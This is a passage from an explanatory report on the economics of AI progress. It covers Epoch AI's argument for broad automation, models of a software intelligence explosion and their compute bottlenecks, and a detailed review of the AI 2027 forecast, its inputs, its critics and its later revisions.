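
Erdil and Matthew Barnett make the economic case in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. US output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. They estimate that public and private research and development contributed about 0.4 percentage points of that, or a fifth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job. The US also spends about 20 times more on labour in general than on research labour, so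 they expect AI to create far more value by automating ordinary work than by automating research.

They also doubt that AI can take over research first. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job, and for only one of the five most important. The others involved things like handling samples, using instruments and directing studies. By the time AI can do all of this, they argue, it will be able to do most other jobs too.

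Their figure of a fifth probably understates the importance of research. Firms keep buying more equipment per worker partly because new technology makes it worth buying, and without new technology this investment would eventually bring little growth. Like the other historical estimates, the figure is a poor guide to what a thousandfold increase in research effort would do. Epoch AI concedes that automating research alone would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

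Their point about inputs is stronger. Patel asked for a historical case in which a country had to produce much more of something without a key input. Erdil answered that one material can often replace another, but that replacing labour with capital, or in-person work with remote work, is much harder. The Manhattan Project fits his answer. When copper was scarce, its engineers borrowed over 13,000 tonnes of silver from the US Treasury for their magnets, but they found no substitute for the months it took to enrich the uranium.

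Patel suggested that AI could avoid the slow human economy by building robot factories, and any laboratories it needed, in a desert. Erdil found this much more plausible than an explosion in software alone. But because chip production draws on materials and machines from all over the world, he thought the smallest self-sufficient industrial system would be larger than a single city, though it could be much smaller than the world economy.

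Erdil and Besiroglu may be wrong about dates. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil gave a median of about 20 years for automating all remote work, and Besiroglu expects it somewhat sooner. Besiroglu told Patel that if human-level AI arrived as early as 2027, the chance of a software-only explosion would be quite high, since AI would have reached that level with relatively little computing power.

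Their preferred scenario is still extreme by historical standards, with the economy growing more than 30% a year once AI and robots can do most work. At exactly 30%, the world economy would grow as much in about 3.4 years as it does in thirty years at 3%. That is about nine times as fast, close to what Amodei, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, and it would require new factories, mines and power stations throughout the economy.

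## AI research that speeds up AI research

Companies can improve AI software without adding chips or building factories. The term "software intelligence explosion" refers to AI progress that accelerates through better algorithms alone, while the number of chips stays fixed.

### How the loop works

Software here means everything except the chips: the structure of the neural network, the training method, the data, and the tools and instructions around the finished model. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI systems searching for the next improvement. If training becomes more efficient, a company can instead train a larger and more capable model on the same chips.

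AI software already improves quickly with people doing most of the research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, collect several measurements. The computation needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. For language models, training efficiency doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023. Running costs have halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, but not through better software alone. Eth and Davidson estimate that efficiency doubles about every 6 months for both training and running. A figure from Cunningham and colleagues implies a slightly slower pace, with a doubling about every 9 months. They found that better algorithms cut the time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and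 2026.

Eth and Davidson explain the feedback with an imaginary workforce of AI researchers. It starts with one researcher, who writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two researchers. Suppose the second doubling takes 6 papers and the third takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write 6 papers, and four need four and a half months to write 18. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress slows.

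If the second doubling instead takes only 3 papers, and each later one takes 50% more papers than the one before, the doublings last 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many would fit into 8 months. In both examples, ideas get harder to find and the workforce doubles each time, but the number of papers needed triples in the first and rises by only half in the second. The return to research, r, is about 0.63 in the first example and 1.7 in the second.

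### What happens above and below r = 1

The idea production function gives the same result. When research effort is proportional to the level of software, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). Since r is λ divided by β, this equals 2^(λ(1−1/r)). With λ = 1 it becomes

change in speed per doubling = 2^(1 − 1/r)

If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and each doubling is shorter than the last. If the first doubling takes a time T, all the later ones together with it take

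T / (1 − 2^(−(1 − 1/r)))

The table works this out for a first doubling of one month.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 135% | 4.5 years | never |
| 1 | 100% | 10 months | never |
| 1.2 | 89% | 6.3 months | 9.2 months |
| 2 | 71% | 3.3 months | 3.4 months |
| 3 | 63% | 2.68 months | 2.70 months |

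The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, and λ affects how abruptly. If λ is 0.5 instead of 1, the whole series takes about 18T when r is 1.2, and 6.3T when r is 2.

The length of the first doubling, T, matters as much as r. At today's pace T is 6 months, and with r = 1.2 the series of doublings would take more than four and a half years. Eth and Davidson guess that the sudden arrival of a huge AI workforce would cut T to a month or two. Much of the speed in their scenario comes from this one-off jump in research effort, and r determines whether it lasts. Even with r at 0.7, a first doubling of one month would lead to a 32-fold improvement within ten months, compared with two and a half years at the present pace.

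An r of exactly 1 would be a coincidence, but Eth and Davidson think people might hold progress near a steady exponential anyway. Governments and companies would restrict progress if it seemed too fast and lift the restrictions if it seemed too slow, much as governments tightened and eased Covid-19 lockdowns.

Physical limits would end the acceleration before the date in the last column. A fixed set of chips can perform only so many operations a second, and every task requires some minimum number of operations. As software approaches that minimum, further research achieves less and less. Acceleration would stop when r fell below 1, before r reached zero. Eth and Davidson argue that the first AI able to automate research will probably be far from the minimum, because its developers will probably have used orders of magnitude more computation to train it than a human brain uses while growing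 up. Far more efficient ways of learning should therefore exist.

If software doubles in efficiency every 6 months, however, ten years of progress is about a millionfold improvement, and twenty years is about a trillionfold. Nobody has shown that software can improve a trillionfold while running on the same chips.

The results also depend on the form of the equation. Ord points out that economists use a power of A mainly because it is convenient. If the growth rate instead rises with the logarithm of A, each doubling adds a fixed amount to the growth rate rather than multiplying it. Starting from A = 2, the second doubling takes 58% as long as the first, the third 42% and the fourth 32%. These times shrink too slowly to have a finite sum, so A never becomes infinite. This matters less for the forecast, because forty such doublings take about 5.4T, compared with 3.4T when r is 2, and forty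 doublings may be more than real software can achieve.

### Estimates of r

Tom Davidson built an early formal model of AI speeding up AI research for Open Philanthropy, in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). In the model, AI takes over more tasks, including research on chips and algorithms, as companies train it with more effective compute. He measured takeoff as the time between AI being able to readily do 20% of all cognitive tasks and being able to do 100%. His median estimate was about three years, with a 10% chance of less than three months. Because the model also let spending and chip technology grow, it did not show what software progress could do alone.

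Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For algorithms in general, the median efficiency gain was 28% a year. The number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, so r is 4. The table lists this estimate and five from Epoch AI, along with what each would imply for an AI software loop with λ = 1.

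| Field | Central estimate of r | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 19% longer |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under given limits) | 1.1 | 6% shorter |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 18% shorter |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 23% shorter |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 39% shorter |
| Algorithms in general | 4 | 41% shorter |

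Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of Epoch AI's five fields, but its r could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4. The data leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as fine-tuning (further training for particular uses), which might double r. They also leave out new abilities, as opposed to cheaper versions of old ones, which might double it again. With these adjustments, Eth and Davidson's range is 1 to 4. Because the historical gains came while computing power was growing quickly, they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world where computing power stays fixed.

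The data cannot support much confidence here. Each adjustment is a judgement and is large enough to turn a fizzle into an explosion or the reverse. The final range runs from half the critical value to twice that value. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) similarly find suggestive but highly uncertain evidence that r is above 1, and they think the models behind the estimates may have the wrong form.

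Davidson and Thomas Houlden turned this uncertainty into probabilities in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). They ran many simulations, varying r from 0.4 to 3.6, the initial speed-up from 2 to 32 times, and how far software could improve before reaching physical limits from a millionfold to 10^16-fold. They gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. A year of progress includes recent gains from both chips and software, so software would have to make up for the missing growth in chips.

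These probabilities apply only once AI has fully automated AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey published in August 2025 by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, in which experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, gave 8%. Both survey figures are lower partly because full automation might not arrive by 2029. Ten years of progress in one year is also only a tenfold speed-up, a quarter of what "twenty years in six months" requires.

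### Experiments need chips

AI researchers can rarely tell whether a new algorithm works just by thinking about it, so they train one model with the change and another without it, and compare the results. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and final training runs took the other 10%.

How much this would hold back a larger workforce depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, here between research labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that salaries make up around a third of the cost of developing leading models. With that share, the formula for weak links implies that unlimited labour could raise research effort to at most 1.5 times its original level if σ is 0.5, 2.6 times if it is 0.7 and 38 times if it is 0.9. If σ is 1 or more, there is no limit, and at exactly 1 a thousandfold increase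 in labour raises research effort tenfold.

A fixed supply of compute also makes the condition for an explosion stricter. If σ is 1 and labour accounts for a third of research effort, doubling the number of AI researchers raises effort by only 26%, so the loop accelerates only if r is above 3. With a labour share of one half, r must be above 2, which is equivalent to halving Eth and Davidson's estimate of r. If σ is below 1, extra labour becomes less and less useful, and the loop eventually slows down whatever the value of r.

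Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ, or how easily compute can replace researchers, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily substitute compute for researchers should respond by buying far more compute per researcher, while one that needs both in fixed proportions should hardly change the ratio.

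Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of the calculation. When they counted all research compute equally, σ was about 2.6, so labour could readily replace compute. When they instead measured compute by how many experiments it could run near the size of the largest current models, σ was close to zero, so extra labour without extra compute would be nearly useless. The results differed because the largest models grew so fast that companies could afford many more operations per researcher but not many more experiments of that size. In a paper with Cunningham and colleagues, both economists call the findings inconclusive.

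The disagreement is therefore about how large a useful experiment has to be. Eth and Davidson argue that experiments should need less computing power as algorithms improve. If researchers could train a model as capable as GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments at that level. But this helps only if experiments at older levels of capability remain informative. If researchers always have to test ideas on models as large as the latest ones, a fixed stock of chips will allow no more tests than before, even with more efficient algorithms.

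Some evidence suggests that small experiments can be enough. OpenAI accurately predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But it was predicting how a known method would perform at a larger size. Predicting which of two new methods will work better at that size is harder, because the method that does better in small models may do worse in large ones.

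AI researchers could also waste less compute. Eth and Davidson suggest that these researchers could find mistakes before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. This could help a lot, but the gain is limited. If nine out of ten experiments are now wasted, running only the useful ones would make the same compute at most ten times as productive. Researchers could also focus on improving the instructions and tools that existing models use, which requires little training. In the extreme case, AI might design intelligent programs that need no training, though nobody has come close to doing this for a system as capable as today's language models.

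Cunningham and colleagues propose a direct test in which AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. The experiment would be cheaper if AI supplied the extra labour. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be subjective, but they would address the question more directly than ten years of data on prices and hiring.

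### Algorithms that need scale

Growing compute may also have caused some of the past gains in software. Hans Gundlach and others (2025), whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that improvements in pretraining, the main stage of training, depended on model size. Efficiency rose about 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold a year for the largest ones. Some new algorithms are much better than old ones only when a company has enough chips to use them at scale.

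Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which AI capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. Suppose a company has 100 units of training compute. Raising algorithmic efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 has no effect until the company gets more chips. A software explosion would stop at that point even if AI researchers kept discovering better algorithms.

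The past may be a poor guide here, because developers knew they would soon have more chips and so looked for methods that worked on larger models. If no more chips were coming, they would look for methods that suited a fixed amount of compute. The 700-fold improvement in training a model to GPT-2's level partly supports this argument. GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards, yet efficiency at that level improved about 2.5-fold a year, which matches Gundlach's estimate for the largest models. But some of the methods may have come from work on larger models, and in a software explosion there would be no larger models to take methods from.

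### Retraining

A better training method doesn't help until someone trains a model with it, and large training runs take months. According to Ord's argument, growth could never reach infinity if every generation of AI had to wait for a training run of the same length.

Eth and Davidson answer that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. Suppose training takes two months and AI researchers make it 30 times as efficient. The company could use a factor of ten to train a more capable model and the remaining factor of three to finish in 20 days. If it repeated this, the runs would take 60 days, then 20, then 7, and so on, for a total of three months.

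This requires the AI researchers to find a 30-fold improvement every time, first within weeks and later within days. Training runs also cannot become arbitrarily short, because training is a long sequence of small adjustments, each starting from the result of the last. The forecast does not depend on arbitrarily short runs, however. If every run took two months and every generation brought a 30-fold gain, software would improve a trillionfold in about 16 months. Whether gains that large are available each time depends on r and on the supply of experiments. Retraining would therefore probably delay an explosion, as Eth and Davidson conclude, and would matter most if each generation brought only a small gain.

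### The strength of the loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues calculate whether AI is already improving itself enough for progress to keep speeding up without more staff, chips or other outside inputs. They divide this feedback loop into three relationships.

The return to research, r, compares how fast algorithmic efficiency grows with how fast research inputs grow. One estimate is that algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year. The number of researchers and the compute for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1.

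The second is the effect of better algorithms on AI capability, which they measure with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines results from many tests. They estimate this effect from how models' scores rise with training compute, assuming that doubling the efficiency of algorithms has the same effect as doubling training compute. Their elasticity of 6.5 means each doubling adds about 4.5 points.

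The third is the effect of capability on research, for which they have almost no direct evidence. They therefore calculate how large it would need to be. The loop accelerates if

1 × 6.5 × (increase in research effort per ECI point) > 1

so each additional point has to raise research effort by at least 15%. At that rate, 4.5 points double research effort. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency then brings just enough extra research effort for the next doubling to take the same time. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so switching from one model to the other would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

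Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with a rough estimate of the actual effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI was not yet speeding up engineering at that time. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by 48%, which is less than the 100% required.

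The true effect is probably smaller. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and human labour is only part of research effort. Technical workers in a 2026 METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would give 2% to 4% per point.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms have improved, and each implies a different return to research. The table keeps their other assumptions unchanged.

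| Yearly improvement in algorithms | r | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining at small scale) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining at the largest scale) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (pretraining; the value they use) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all software) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all software, estimated in 2026) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the last estimate, the loop would already be self-sustaining if the fourfold gain were real, but not if the gain were twofold. This row may overstate r, because companies have recently increased their research effort too, and r is lower if that effort has grown faster than threefold a year. For example, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

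The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. Suppose AI doubled productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last 4. The average gain would still be 9% per point, but over the last 4 it would be about 17%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect has been increasing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

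They also suggest a second, more demanding way to estimate the effect, based on the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers and on how well greater capability substitutes for more copies. Using the only available estimates of that substitution, which date from 2023, running AI would have to account for at least half of all research spending to reach 15%. No company has published how much of its research spending goes on running AI.

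Cunningham and colleagues measure a loop in which people still do much of the research, while Eth and Davidson consider what happens after AI has replaced every human researcher, so the two results are compatible. As AI took over more of the research, each improvement in AI would have a larger effect, and a loop that is too weak today could pass the threshold later. If experiments remained the bottleneck, even full automation might not be enough to pass it.

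### More than one loop

Several feedback loops can accelerate together even if none could do so alone. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek analysed such combinations in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (April 2026), treating research fields as a network where progress in one can help the others.

Suppose one group of AI researchers improves training and another improves the efficiency of running models. Suppose also, to use invented numbers, that a 1% improvement in either field increases the pace of improvement in that field by 0.7% and in the other by 0.4%. If only one field improved, its percentage growth would slow over time, because each 1% improvement would raise its pace by only 0.7%. If both improve by 1%, the pace in each rises by 1.1%, so percentage growth in both speeds up.

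A test that Cunningham and colleagues describe suggests that at least one of these links is weak. METR researchers asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents seem to have run out of easy improvements. More efficient models would allow longer searches, but these would add little in a case like this. This is a single optimisation task, though, and a more capable model might find what these agents missed.

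The slower loop, in which better AI brings in money for more chips, could also keep AI progress accelerating even if software improvements alone could not, but it is easier to obstruct. Developers cancelled $85 billion of American data-centre projects in three years because of opposition and other obstacles, according to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Such cancellations would hardly affect a software explosion that ran on existing chips.

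### Growth spurts and narrow progress

Even a feedback loop that passes the threshold may speed up progress only briefly. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to be much better at improving some parts of AI development than others.

Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. By Amdahl's law, training as a whole can become at most twice as efficient. Progress would speed up at first and then stall until AI could improve the other process too.

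Some processes are also close to their limits. Software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where AI can easily check its results, such as when it tries to make a finished model run faster. A new basic design for neural networks is harder to test, because researchers may have to train a large model before they know whether it works. If long-term progress comes mainly from new designs, an early burst of efficiency gains could be a misleading sign of what follows.

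An acceleration might also be limited to the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms. Computers are already better than people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, and AI can practise these with immediate feedback. Broad capabilities, such as judging which research is worth doing or learning quickly in an unfamiliar workplace, may need data that are slow to collect. Each improvement in algorithms would then improve these broad capabilities less, possibly too little for them to accelerate as well.

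Cunningham and colleagues expect mathematics, software and some computational chemistry to benefit from the same kind of progress as AI research, because AI can check much of its work in these fields without waiting for results from the outside world. They add that a narrow acceleration might become a broad one if an AI system trying only to raise its test scores discovered how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning while in use. Either discovery would reduce AI's need for data, which is one of the main reasons to expect broad capabilities to lag behind.

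## AI 2027: a dated timetable and its record so far

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives dates for a software intelligence explosion, which makes the claim of a takeoff within months easier to test. The scenario, published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, through a takeoff that begins in March 2027 and reaches superintelligence that December. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group.

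The authors thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later. Co-author Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, gives the argument for a timescale of months. It assumes that the first milestone arrives in March 2027 and estimates how long the remaining milestones would take with no increase in training compute. The median estimate is about a year.

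### Four milestones

A superhuman coder does all the coding in AI research as well as the company's best programmer. With 5% of its compute, the company must be able to run 30 times as many of these coders as it has human researchers, each working 30 times as fast as that programmer. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all of AI research, including choosing experiments. A superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the best human researcher is twice that person's lead over the company's median researcher, measured on a logarithmic scale. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best professionals in every kind of mental work.

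Each milestone has a progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 5, one week of research with AI help brings as much software progress as five weeks without it.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Median forecast (80% range) | Multiplier | Time for a year of unaided progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | assumed | 5 | 73 days |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 | 15 days |
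| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 | 35 hours |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 | 4.4 hours |

The ranges are very wide. If nobody adds training compute, Kokotajlo and Lifland give at least a 10% chance that superintelligence arrives more than seventy years after the first milestone.

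### From human years to months

For each gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long people would need to close it without AI help, with a fixed staff and supply of chips. They then divide that time by the multiplier, which rises as AI improves.

Take the step from the superhuman to the superintelligent AI researcher, which they think would take people 19 years. At a constant multiplier of 25, it would take 19/25 of a year, or about nine months. But the multiplier climbs to 250 along the way. If it grows by a constant percentage for each equal share of the distance covered, a gap of H human years takes

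H × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

years, where m₁ and m₂ are the multipliers at the start and the end. For 19 years this gives 3.6 months, which matches the median of their simulation.

| Step | Time for people alone | Multiplier | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder to AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months |
| AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
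| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |
| All three | 118 years | | about 10 months |

*AI 2027* fits more than a century of progress into ten months, but it measures that progress in years of work by a team that never grows. In the model, progress depends on cumulative research effort, and Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that about ten years' worth has accumulated by the time AI matches a median researcher. Another 118 years would raise the total roughly twelvefold. If research inputs kept tripling every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate they recently have, cumulative effort would grow that much in a little over two years. By that measure, the takeoff in *AI 2027* amounts to a few years of progress at the recent pace rather than decades.

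### Data and judgement

Most of the inputs are the authors' own guesses, and the few that come from data rest on very small surveys.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time for people to get from coder to AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | Judgement |
| Multiplier for the superhuman coder | 5 | Five guessed factors, which combine to 5.8 |
| Research speed with a tenth of the compute | 40% of normal | Poll of 6 AI safety researchers, who gave 60%; adjusted downwards |
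| Speed-up if all staff were as good as the best and not the median | 6.25 times | Survey of 8 friends who work or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind |
| Speed-up from 30 copies of each employee at 30 times the speed | 5 times | Interviews with 5 current or former AI company researchers; answers from 1.5 to 20 |
| Multiplier for superintelligence | 2,000 | Judgement |

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the multiplier of 25 in three ways. First, they added up possible sources of speed and got 417, which they set aside because it felt too high. Second, they started with researchers who work 30 times faster but have a thirtieth of the compute per unit of working time, which leaves a speed-up of about 7. They multiplied this by 3 for the extra copies and by 2.5 for higher ability, then roughly halved it because copies share blind spots, which gave 26. Third, they took the answer of 5 from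 the interviews, doubled it because the question covered all AI progress and not only software, and multiplied by 2.5 for ability, which gave about 24.

They were surprised that the last two methods agreed so closely, but the estimates are not independent because both use the factor of 2.5 from the same eight friends. With the third method, the five interview answers would give multipliers ranging from 7.5 to 100.

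The 19-year figure is just as sensitive to its assumptions. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume ten years of accumulated research when AI matches a median researcher and five more to match the best one, so the total grows by half, from 10 years to 15. The next milestone is twice as far away, so the total must grow by half twice more, from 15 years to about 34, a gap of 19 years. If matching the best researcher took ten more years instead of five, the total would have to double twice, from 20 years to 80. That gap of 60 years would take 11 months to close instead of 3.6.

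Kokotajlo and Lifland call the surveys "better than nothing", and in December 2025 they added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuition. They also consulted professional forecasters at FutureSearch. Four of them put the first step at between six and seven months, and three put the second at a year. Both estimates are longer than Kokotajlo and Lifland's but still imply fast progress.

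### Criticisms and replies

The date of the first milestone is disputed. *AI 2027* estimated it partly with a separate model that extrapolated the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In one version, each doubling of that length took 10% less time than the one before, so with a first doubling of four and a half months, the curve reaches infinity in under four years. The blogger titotal objected that the data did not justify this curve, which produces an early date almost regardless of the length of the tasks AI can complete today.

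In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland argues that people cannot avoid relying on some estimate. For example, a student considering law school has to guess whether AI will make the degree worthless. That is a good reason to make a forecast, but it doesn't support one curve over another. The group later looked for methods that depend less on the curve's shape.

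Steve Newman, a software engineer, raises broader doubts in Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*. He identifies four things that must all happen for the scenario to work:

- AI has to speed up its own development enormously. A 2,500-fold speed-up, the figure he takes from the scenario, could come from choosing experiments ten times better, learning five times more from each, avoiding the half that bugs would ruin and using 25 times less compute per experiment. Any one of these would be remarkable.
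- AI's uneven abilities have to even out, so that it can do messy work as well as it solves puzzles.
- Nearly all of this has to happen inside the laboratory. Waymo found out that its self-driving taxis would honk at one another all night only after it rented a car park for them in San Francisco.
- People have to build the first superhuman coder largely without the acceleration that it would bring.

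Newman adds that the timetable also depends on nothing else going badly wrong, and surprises usually delay complicated projects. Kokotajlo replied that this is the well-known planning fallacy. The model does include terms for unexpected delays, but Newman isn't convinced they are large enough. Lifland responded to the point about uneven abilities by saying that large coding projects also require judgement, such as noticing when an approach is failing, and that AI could apply this skill to other work. Neither reply addresses the lack of real-world feedback, which matters most for the last milestone because that milestone covers every profession.

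The fourth requirement depends partly on the multiplier of 5. Newman points out that making researchers five times more productive speeds up progress by less than five times, because compute and data are also limits. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree. They start from coding that is about 100 times faster, and their multiplier is much lower than 100 because experiments still take time. Much of the speedup they expect comes from using chips better. A team that now gets a fifth of the company's compute would gain little from having all of it, since the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. With almost instant coding, the company could put all its chips behind its best project and run it nearly five times faster.

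Critics also apply Amdahl's law to steps that stay slow, such as gathering data from people. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI can change which work is worth doing. If it picks experiments that are each worth three times as much, research goes three times faster even though every experiment takes as long as before. This is correct, but it makes the argument depend on "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. They think AI could eventually exceed the best people by a factor of at least 1,000 in experiment selection alone. Their evidence is that the eight friends estimated their best colleagues' taste to be 3.25 times as good as the median colleague's, and that they see no sign of a ceiling near the top. Extrapolating from 3 to 1,000 is a guess, as they largely admit.

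AI 2027 also assumes an r of about 4, well above Davidson's later estimate of 1.2, because it gives more weight to new abilities than to more efficient versions of old ones.

### The revised model

At the end of December 2025, the group replaced both forecasts with the AI Futures Model, which simulates coding, research taste and compute together. Its first milestone, the automated coder, is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median forecast for this was then late 2029. In November, Gary Marcus had already pointed to the lengthening forecasts in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* and called the original scenario a work of fiction.

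By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved forward to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. The update also changed the model so that software improvements take effect only after new training runs, which lowered the estimated chance of a very fast takeoff.

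The uplift method can be done by hand. Kokotajlo assumed an uplift of 2 in August 2026 and an automated coder at an uplift of 20, so the part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, or about 4.2 doublings. At five months each, that takes 21 months and gives a date of May 2028. The date depends heavily on the inputs. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift, and their answers imply a doubling time of about three and a half months. Those figures would bring the date forward to mid-2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for uplift, 1.04, with his own doubling time, would delay it to spring 2030.

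All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. However, the same people chose the inputs for each, and the AI Futures Project concedes that their existing views may have subconsciously biased those choices.

### Behind schedule, then ahead on one measure

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project's February 2026 review of its own scenario, put progress on measurable indicators at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, what takes 12 months in the scenario takes about 18 in reality, and the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

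The score combines very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew almost exactly as fast as in a typical run of the original model that matched the scenario's dates. However, that was only 66% of the speed shown in a graph the authors had published, which contained an error. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, so the authors averaged by category to reduce its weight. A plain average gives 75%.

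AI 2027 did worst on the indicator closest to the takeoff claim, AI's boost to software research. Second Thoughts points out that the measured boost was only 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted. The AI Futures Project (2026) replied that this assessment was arguably too harsh. It explained that the scenario started from too high a level because the project had overestimated the boost in early 2025, when it did not yet know of a METR experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

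In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the overall figure to about 75%, and in August the group gave a range of 70% to 90%. They judged the scenario accurate about early 2026, when AI takes over much of the coding. They considered mid-2026 more of a miss, because China had not merged its AI companies' efforts into one national project.

Then, in November 2026, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times faster, which would put its contribution five months ahead of the scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance.

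All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Lifland's earlier median for the AI researcher was about 2030. The median was February 2027 in the runs of their model that matched the 1.7 figure. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

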